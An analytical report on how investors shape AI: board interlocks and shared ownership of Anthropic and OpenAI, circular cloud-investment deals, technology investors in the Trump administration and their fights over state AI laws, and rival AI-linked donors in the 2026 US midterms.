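- John Doerr was a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, which had invested in Together AI, a competitor of Google's cloud business. Doerr had not taken part in new investments for more than seven years.

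Hoffman's seats at Microsoft and Tome come closest to what section 8 describes. Andreessen's position is different, because a firm's investment in a rival does not by itself make the firm's partner a director there. Meyer says none of the arrangements was illegal, because section 8 covers only listed companies. That reading seems wrong. The statute refers to "any two corporations", and *Anticompetitive Directors*, a 2025 law review article by Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, applies it to private companies as well.

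Boards usually deal with these conflicts by asking the director to leave the room when the rival comes up. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, doubted that this would work for AI, which affects every part of a technology company's strategy. The better precedent may be Schmidt, who left Apple's board in 2009 when Apple and Google began to compete in smartphones. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, countered that companies often want directors because they know what is going on across an industry, and that people in California have long believed that letting knowledge spread between firms creates value.

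Miles and colleagues measured how common interlocks are, using PitchBook's data on boards and its lists of competitors, which are more precise than broad industry categories. Among companies with at least five known board members, 8.1 per cent shared a director with a direct competitor. In 9.9 per cent, an investment firm had one employee on the company's board and another on a competitor's. Overall, 13.4 per cent had at least one of the two kinds of interlock, so about 4.6 per cent had both (8.1 + 9.9 − 13.4). In software and other information technology, 16.9 per cent had at least one.

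About 65 per cent of the people who sat on the boards of two competing companies led investment funds with money in those companies. Yaron Nili, a law professor at Duke University, told Fortune that interlocks are a by-product of venture capital, where firms invest in similar start-ups and often get a board seat with a large investment. This explains how interlocks can arise without anyone planning to restrain competition, but section 8 applies regardless of motive.

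It is less clear whether the law covers two employees of the same firm. Miles and colleagues argue that it can, since both may be acting as agents of the investor. In August 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) described a US Justice Department investigation, then almost a year old, into Ben Horowitz's seat on the board of the data company Databricks and his partner Martin Casado's seat on the board of a competitor, Fivetran. The department may still close the investigation without acting. Its decision could affect many firms, because the 2025 study found 4,632 interlocks of this kind, as reported in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026).

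None of this means that the 95 investors who hold shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken the law. Section 8 of the Clayton Act concerns who sits on companies' boards, and most of these investors have no seat on either board.

### Small stakes and founders' votes

The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq each led large funding rounds in Anthropic but own only 1 to 2 per cent of it. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 '몸값' 2조달러 기대…지분 1%만 가져도 27조원* that these stakes put them among the largest outside investors. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in mid-2026, 1 per cent was worth almost $10 billion. An investor with that much at stake can probably speak to the company's leaders, but 1 per cent of the shares will rarely decide a vote.

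Even far larger stakes bring little formal control. Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7 per cent of its shares and Google 13.7 per cent after its listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Those shares generally carry no votes, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1 per cent of the voting power. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust meant to keep the company to its mission.

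Investors might still have influence if Anthropic badly needed their money, but it had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. Investors were also eager for more of its shares. The price rose 17 per cent on the first day of trading in November, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. A shareholder who threatened to sell would have had no trouble finding a buyer, so the threat would not have worried Anthropic much.

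### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Amazon and Google have a stronger hold on Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing, about six times its cash. If a supplier delayed delivery or raised prices, Anthropic could lose months in training a new model. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2023, when Microsoft's cloud and job offers helped bring Altman back.

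Anthropic is in a safer position than OpenAI was then because it buys from both Amazon and Google, which compete with each other. It could move some of its work from one to the other, though probably not quickly. PitchBook (2026) notes that the two companies are Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest commercial partners, so a cut in their support would damage its revenue and its finances at the same time. It would also reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic, which gives both companies a reason not to put pressure on it.

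Much of the money that suppliers invest in AI laboratories comes back to them. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a laboratory's shares and the laboratory spends the whole sum on that company's cloud. The cloud company then has its cash back, a stake in the laboratory and $10 billion of extra revenue. In effect, it has traded computing power for shares, but someone looking only at its sales might think demand had grown without its investment.

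| Supplier and customer | Supplier's investment | Customer's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more agreed | More than $100 billion of cloud services over ten years |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40 billion | Cloud services and AI chips |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | More than $13 billion | A further $250 billion of cloud services |

The first two rows come from KSL and the third from documents that Cen and colleagues collected. Amazon's $33 billion investment would cover only a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, and Microsoft's would cover about 5 per cent of OpenAI's commitment. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, so the suppliers are not simply getting their own money back. The larger danger is that they have built data centres for customers who may not be able to pay.

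Some circular deals involve several companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys cloud services from Microsoft. The deals took place at different times and for different sums, so they do not show that Microsoft's own money returned to it. Announced sums can also be larger than the actual investments. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive later said the figure was "never a commitment", and in February 2026 the company was reportedly close to investing about $20 billion.

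### Whether shared owners soften competition

Economists worry about common owners because an investor with shares in rival companies can lose money when one competes harder against another. In a hypothetical example, OpenAI considers a price cut that would raise its own profits by $3 billion and reduce Anthropic's by $5 billion. An investor who owned 1 per cent of OpenAI alone would gain $30 million, but one who also owned 1 per cent of Anthropic would lose $20 million overall. The second investor would prefer OpenAI to keep its prices unchanged, but would need some way to influence its decision.

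Directors can influence the companies whose boards they sit on. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the 2025 study, told Fortune that people who owe a duty to two rivals will not want either to do anything that hurts the other, and may encourage them to merge. When the delivery company DoorDash agreed to buy its competitor Instacart for $17 billion in 2026, Sequoia partners sat on both boards. The deal fits Lemley's warning, but the companies had discussed merging in 2021 and may have had other reasons to do so. Research reviewed by Miles and colleagues links such ties between boards, known as interlocks, to higher prices and fewer new products.

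The evidence is weaker for owners without board seats. Several studies, most famously of American airlines, found less competition where the same large funds owned shares in rival companies. Other economists re-examined the airline data and found that the result might be due to how the original researchers measured ownership and market share. Miles and colleagues, who want stricter rules on directors, accept that nobody has established how passive shareholders would reduce competition.

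Anthropic and OpenAI do not behave as if their owners had told them to avoid competing. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes their rivalry as bitter and suggests that the AI boom might have come more slowly without it. OpenAI has also tried to keep its investors out of Anthropic, and Anthropic has placed restrictions on its bankers. This is fairly strong evidence against a general truce, but it does not rule out weaker competition on particular products. Testing for that would require comparing prices, which nobody seems to have done.

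Shared ownership could also affect what investors want from governments. A rule that moved customers from OpenAI to Anthropic would make little difference to someone with equal stakes in both, but a limit on how much computing any laboratory may use would reduce the value of both stakes and the sales of the cloud and chip companies. But there is no public record of a shared investor persuading both laboratories to take the same position, and NDTV describes them as rivals in their policy proposals too.

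An investor with shares in only one laboratory would have much the same reason to oppose a limit on the whole industry as an investor with shares in several, so such opposition would be weak evidence that shared ownership matters. Rules that help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense, or the reverse, would provide a better test. Of the two, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures have backed only OpenAI, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst have backed only Anthropic. If shared ownership matters, these four firms should take sides on such rules more often than Sequoia or Founders Fund, which own shares in both.

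## Technology investors in the US government, 2024 to 2026

After the 2024 election, President Trump brought several technology investors into his administration, where they could change the rules for the whole AI industry, far more influence than a 1 per cent stake in an AI company would give them. David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios worked on AI policy in the White House, and J. D. Vance, a former venture capitalist, became vice president. Sacks, Kratsios and Vance had all worked with or for Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that spent much of 2024 fighting an AI safety bill in California.

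### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. In its final form it covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer over mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm, so well-connected people were active on both sides.

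Andreessen Horowitz, the incubator Y Combinator, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. They made several different arguments:

- Anyone can download and alter an open model, so its developer cannot guarantee what others will do with it. Faced with liability, companies like Meta might stop releasing models.
- Start-ups would suffer from the cost and uncertainty, and some would leave California.
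- Risks to national security are a matter for Congress, and separate state laws would slow American companies down. OpenAI made this argument in a letter to Wiener.

The argument about start-ups was weak on the bill's direct effects, because few start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. It was stronger on the likely indirect effects, since many small companies build their products on free models from large ones. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who argued for open models, also ran a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had funded.

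The old PayPal circle split over the bill. Elon Musk supported it, while Sacks and his friends in venture capital mostly did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then gave the bill cautious support.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in risky settings. Newsom was faulting the bill for covering too little, which is nearly the reverse of the investors' complaint. But 12 days earlier, on stage with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, he had expressed concern about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, which was the investors' argument.

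The investors therefore probably had some influence on Newsom, but he had enough other reasons to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it, and the state depends heavily on taxes from technology companies. The investors' victory was also partial, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though it doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down.

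Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner, had been one of the bill's most vocal critics. In December 2024 he told a conference that he no longer wanted to drive the debate on regulation, according to *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024). That month Trump named Sacks and Krishnan as his advisers.

### Private group chats

In April 2025 Ben Smith of the news site Semafor reported that technology investors had been discussing politics with writers and activists in private Signal and WhatsApp chats since 2020. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was among the most active members, and Krishnan had helped organise some of the early groups. Thomas Chatterton Williams, a writer who had belonged to one of the groups, told Smith that an outsider would assume the members had reached their conclusions independently, when they had been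 talking to one another.

Smith's reporting is valuable because outsiders can rarely see ties of this kind. It gives a glimpse of people forming opinions together, whereas a map of investments would show only that they agree. But Smith was mainly explaining why part of Silicon Valley had moved towards Trump, and he did not trace any AI policy to a chat. The members also quarrelled, and Sacks left a large group called Chatham House that spring during an argument over Trump's tariffs.

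### Who worked for whom

| Person | Office | Ties to Thiel or Andreessen Horowitz | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. Vance | Vice president since January 2025 | Worked at Thiel's Mithril Capital; Thiel backed his own fund, Narya Capital | Vice president |
| David Sacks | AI and crypto adviser, January 2025 to March 2026 | Worked with Thiel at PayPal; wrote for the Stanford Review, which Thiel founded | Co-chair of the president's science council |
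| Michael Kratsios | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy since March 2025 | Chief of staff at Thiel Capital; finance chief at Thiel's Clarium Capital | Same office; co-chair of the science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior AI policy adviser until June 2026 | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, 2021 to November 2024 | Outside adviser |

*How Peter Thiel’s network of right-wing techies is infiltrating Donald Trump’s White* (Mathews, 2024) is the source for most of the links to Thiel. Thiel introduced Vance to Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2021, and his venture firm, Founders Fund, still listed Narya as an affiliate in regulatory filings in late 2024. Kratsios's time at Clarium is described in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series of profiles by the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog. He later became a managing director of Scale AI, a data company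 that Founders Fund had backed. Trump also chose Scott Kupor, managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, to run the federal personnel office (Fortune, 2025).

These ties certainly gave access. The introduction to Trump plausibly changed Vance's career, and Sacks recruited Krishnan, as Krishnan later said. It is harder to show that Thiel influenced what these men did in office. He gave no money to any campaign in 2024, telling Fortune that he was no longer convinced money mattered in federal elections. Kratsios had served in Trump's first administration, so by 2025 he did not need Thiel's recommendation.

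### Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks served as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365. The status let him remain a paid general partner at his venture firm, Craft Ventures. In September 2025 Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The White House maintained that only the days on which he did the job counted. According to Reuters, he left the post in March 2026, 14 months after he started, and said he had reached the end of his time as a special employee.

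Officials normally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. A White House memo of 5 March 2025 exempted Sacks from this rule for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported. This let him help write rules for cryptocurrency companies as a group, but not decide a case about a single company. He received a separate waiver for AI. Vance needed no waiver because the conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to the president or vice president.

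Sacks and his firm, Craft, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He also sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But a New York Times investigation, summarised by Gizmodo, found that he and his firm still had 708 technology investments, 449 of them (63 per cent) with some connection to AI. That figure overstates how specific the conflict was, because almost any software company now uses AI. An investor with hundreds of small stakes has little reason to favour one company, but gains from policies that raise the value of the whole sector.

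Sacks has defended himself on his podcast. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked any rigorous analysis.

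The sales are evidence that Sacks gave something up, but they provide no information about the investments he kept. The ethics office's approval carries less weight than it normally would, because Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver. Sam Altman and Benioff also praised Sacks in public, but neither was disinterested, and OpenAI was lobbying for a measure that Sacks was about to deliver.

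### The repeal and the action plan

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. He had promised to do so at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. Sacks did not have a government job until January 2025. Technology investors may have influenced the promise, but the repeal did not depend on having them in the White House.

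The AI action plan of July 2025 is a better candidate. Trump ordered it three days after his inauguration and assigned it to Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser. ML Strategies' *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025) calls Sacks its lead architect, and Krishnan helped draft it. The plan recommended removing "onerous regulation", speeding up permits for data centres and chip factories, and using AI throughout the federal government. It also advised agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend money.

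The plan recommended some safety work, including research into how AI models work and how to control them, and gave the government's AI testing centre the job of checking advanced models for national security risks. Another Republican administration would probably also have wanted more data centres and fewer rules, so the investors' influence is more plausible in details such as the plan's support for open models, which Andreessen Horowitz had defended in California.

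### Four attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. The investors and their allies repeatedly sought preemption, which would have undone laws like SB 53 in every state at once.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the budget bill | The House passed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
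| Late 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws | Trump signed it |
| 2026 | A policy framework asking Congress for national rules | Needs an act of Congress |

Alabama Public Radio's *Trump's AI adviser faces questions over use of position* (2025) describes Sacks as the architect of the December order. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order for months, and Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against Sacks's policies. He told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that opening a nail salon in Washington took ten times more regulation than building advanced AI.

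This is the best evidence that the investors' positions in government mattered, because it comes close to Dahl's test. Sacks was in open conflict with nearly the whole Senate, many state officials and part of Trump's own movement. He had proposed the idea several times, and the White House had shelved it before Trump finally agreed. Probably no one else would have kept proposing it.

But the order gave the investors much less than they had asked Congress for. A president can't cancel a state law. He can only send lawyers to challenge it, and it stays in force unless a court strikes it down. The investors had persuaded a president, who could act alone, but not a majority of Congress, much as the campaign against extinction risk got further with a British prime minister than with the US Senate.

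### China and the incumbents

Two arguments recur in this agenda. The first is that the United States is in a race with China and that regulation would make it lose. The action plan was titled *Winning the Race*, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future with "hand-wringing about safety". According to the Revolving Door Project, Krishnan praised the December order because it would help America to "dominate and lead in this AI race".

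Eric Schmidt's national security commission had made this argument years before the investors did. The investors also applied it selectively. Sacks was instrumental in a deal to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China, reversing restrictions from Trump's first term and Biden's. If the race with China justifies overriding state laws on deepfakes, it would seem to justify withholding the best chips from China too. Krishnan answered that Americans should want their own technology to have the largest market share, including in China. His view is coherent, since Chinese developers who rely on American chips have less reason to build their own, but it is also the policy that earns American chip companies the most money. By July 2026 the Chinese government had blocked its companies from buying the chips, according to the Revolving Door Project.

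The second argument is that safety rules favour the companies already in the lead. In Paris, Vance advised governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Rules can work this way. But if state safety laws protected incumbents, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed them. Instead, they lobbied alongside Andreessen Horowitz to have the laws overridden. The argument fits Anthropic better, because it supported some of the laws. Even then, its proponents would have to show that a law like SB 53 keeps out competitors, when its main duties fall on companies that are already very large.

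### What 17 experts said about industry influence

Most lobbying happens in private, so researchers often have to ask the people who see it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staff member, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts on British or EU policy. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories.

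| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status of technology executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The experts described several forms of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China. They offered their own safety policies as the natural starting point for laws. They also moved discussions into technical detail, and a former congressional staff member compared arguing with them at that level to arguing with the military over its own statistics. One expert cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose others, which many elected officials took as opposition to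 any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm's reputation may have discouraged some proposals before anyone lobbied against them.

Interviews like these can show that a channel exists and how it works, which no register of lobbyists would reveal, but not how often it works or whether it changed a particular decision. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels that included agenda-setting and asked which mattered most, which makes the figure of 15 out of 17 less striking. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly by referral and partly because they were easy to reach, so the sample does not represent any wider group, and people who move in the same circles may repeat the same stories. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had ties to the investors' opponents through large grants from Open Philanthropy.

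The claims the experts did not make are therefore some of the most credible evidence in the study. Most of them did not think industry had captured American AI policy, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Their main worry was that rules would be too weak or never arrive. One economist thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The study shows that the arguments Sacks used were already familiar in Washington a year before he took office. Because the experts gave their views before then, it cannot show that he changed anything.

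### Early access and the action against Anthropic

For a year, the government largely kept out of the AI laboratories' way, as would be expected if the investors controlled AI policy. Krishnan liked to quote Sacks's advice about American technology companies, "let them cook". But in May 2026 Krishnan helped to broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government their models before release, with 30 days to examine them for security risks. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) describes the agreement as one of his last achievements in the job.

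On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set out a voluntary framework of the same kind for the most advanced models. Sacks said it was not an "FDA for AI", referring to the US medicines regulator, because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that companies now need permission in practice, despite the order's terms.

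Altman recommended licensing to the Senate in 2023, and the investors campaigned against it from then on. The government adopted something close to it while Sacks was co-chairing the president's science council and Krishnan was still in the White House. This is strong evidence against the theory that they ran AI policy.

No public evidence shows that Sacks had any part in the decision. Its first target was Anthropic, which he had attacked the previous autumn, and this could suggest that he was using the government against a rival circle. But that does not explain why OpenAI, whose chief executive had praised him, also had to hold back a model. Thiel's circle also had little to gain, since Founders Fund owns shares in Anthropic.

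A more likely explanation is that the models had become capable enough to alarm security officials, and that other people had taken charge. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months while the administration dealt with advancing models. Wiles had spent her career in political campaigns, not venture capital. Sacks and Krishnan could shape policy while the president mainly wanted growth, but they had less to offer once he wanted protection from the models.

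Both men have kept some access. Krishnan planned to start an outside institution on AI policy, and Sacks said he would remain an outside adviser. Sacks and Kratsios lead the science council, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Signal. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of its 13 members as executives or investors with large interests in AI. The council can only advise, but it gives its members a regular way to present proposals to the president.

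### Similar ties among Democrats

The Biden administration had its own network, including Jason Matheny, who advised Biden before running RAND, and Horizon fellows paid partly by Open Philanthropy. In 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Democrats later made a very similar complaint about Sacks.

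The groups stood to gain different things. Sacks kept investments that could rise in value because of his advice, while a nonprofit paid most of the fellows' salaries. But a fellow may hope for another grant or a job, and some of the fellows' funders, including Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

Many of Biden's officials later went into the AI industry. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior staff who now work for AI companies, their investors or their lobbyists. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) finds 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Several had worked on subjects in which their new employers have a direct interest, such as subsidies for chip factories and military technology.

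The tracker has no comparable count for other industries or earlier administrations, so it can't show whether 100 is unusual for a business growing this fast. A job after government also differs from an investment held while in office. An official who hopes to be hired may go easy on a future employer, but may equally want to look formidable, since companies pay more for people who know the rules well. As an example of what such a hire can bring, one of Wei's interviewees cited a top aide to Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums.

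Democrats in opposition face the same objection. In January 2026, 11 advocacy groups wrote to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, that the co-chairs of its new AI commission had deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios. The co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, had not yet held their first meeting with Jeffries, so the groups were objecting to who would set the commission's agenda.

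## Rival AI donors in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress. The previous Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, so supporters and opponents of overriding them both had reason to care who won. Two networks of donors with close ties to the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on opposing sides. This election had equally rich donors on both sides, whereas people who study the influence of the rich usually have to guess what such opposition would have changed.

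### The donors on each side

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports a single federal AI framework that would override stricter state rules. As a super PAC, it may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's database, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm had lobbied for Trump's order against state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. According to the Brennan Center, the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC.

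Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run its party committees. Anthropic has given $40 million to the parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Its employees gave nearly $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that the Public First super PAC raised, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

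Several smaller committees also opposed the industry's candidates, but not all shared Anthropic's outlook. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) distinguishes the safety donors from "AI populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI. The populist committees include Guardrails Alliance, which draws on teachers' unions as well as AI workers, and Tomorrow Together, led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

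The leading donors on the two sides knew each other well. Amodei had been a vice president at OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's current employees also gave to the side their president opposed, so a donor's employer was a poor guide to which side they funded. By early June, OpenAI employees had made 21 donations, worth $57,500, to Alex Bores, the candidate Leading the Future most wanted to defeat. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes a wider split of this kind at the company.

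### From a donation to an advertisement

Leading the Future passes most of its money to affiliates. By mid-October it had given $24.5 million to Think Big, which works on Democratic races, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Another affiliate, American Mission, backs Republicans. These committees hire companies to make and place advertisements. In one Federal Election Commission filing (FEC, 2026), Think Big reported paying $215,803 to a production company in Sparks, Nevada. A viewer who reads the small print sees Think Big's name, but would have to look up its accounts to find Leading the Future, and then Leading the Future's accounts to find Andreessen.

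The committees' spending can also be hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, alleged in a complaint to the commission that American Mission and Think Big had sent more than 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026). The committees deny wrongdoing.

The sources of Public First's money are harder to trace, because much of it comes from a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, Public First Action, gave its three super PACs about $24.3 million. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for elections. The nonprofit could easily have complied, since it said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, and only $20 million had come from Anthropic by then,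 leaving more than $60 million from other donors. But a restricted gift still frees money for campaigns if it pays for work that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded with unrestricted money.

Those figures also suggest that Anthropic supplied less than half of the nonprofit's money, although critics often describe the network as Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check who supplied the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. The criticism is fair, and the industry's side also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, with undisclosed donors.

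### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. The same donors paid for a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission advertisement promoting Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran advertisements for a Republican that sounded friendly to Trump and advertisements for a Democrat that sounded hostile to him. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

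The industry's donors and Public First probably both avoided the subject of AI because they wanted their candidates to win, so they talked about whatever moved the voters in each district. The industry's donors also had an obvious reason of their own, since few candidates would gain from an advertisement promising to stop their state from regulating AI. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Public First did not have this reason, because its cause was popular. The candidates, who would vote on AI laws, knew who had paid.

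Think Big's advertisements accused Bores of "enabling ICE [Immigration and Customs Enforcement] and powering their deportations" because he had once worked for the software company Palantir. *The Influence Machine* notes that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was also one of Leading the Future's backers.

Build American AI did discuss the technology, mostly as a race with China. A WIRED article republished by Tech Oversight (2026) describes sample messages for social media influencers, one of which ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

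### What the totals count

News reports have put AI money in the election at anything from $72 million to more than $180 million. The figures measure different things.

| Amount | What it counts | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | 29 September |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates by all AI-focused super PACs | 6 November |
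| $27.9 million | The industry side's part of the $72.3 million | 6 November |
| $44.4 million | The safety and populist committees' part | 6 November |
| $37.6 million | Spending on candidates by Leading the Future and its affiliates | Early December |
| $26.4 million | Spending on candidates by Public First's two party committees | 1 December |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest figure. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and adding Anthropic's $40 million gives $180 million. If the total was calculated roughly this way, much of it was never available for candidates, because Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections and some of the rest was probably pledged or given to Build American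 AI.

Leading the Future's own accounts support this. Koltai puts its funding at $125 million, but the gifts in White's database add up to about $75 million. Subtracting the $37.6 million spent on candidates from $75 million leaves about $37 million before staff and other costs, which fits the network's report that it finished with more than $20 million unspent. If it had received $125 million, it should have had about $87 million left before those costs.

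The $72.3 million includes money from teachers' unions and from Public First Action's anonymous donors, who may have no ties to the AI industry, so it isn't simply the part of the $180 million that donors spent.

The December figures narrow the gap between the sides. If safety and populist spending has stayed at $44.4 million, its share of the combined total, now about $82 million, has fallen from 61 to 54 per cent. Some of the industry's increase comes from late reports, which raised recorded support for one Senate candidate, Darline Graham, from $3.2 million to $5.2 million after the election. Differences between the two databases may explain the rest. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, could change the totals again.

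### Three races

| Race | Industry side | Safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | At least $17.5 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None by Public First's committees | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Florida's 25th District, House | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $1.6 million to help Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |

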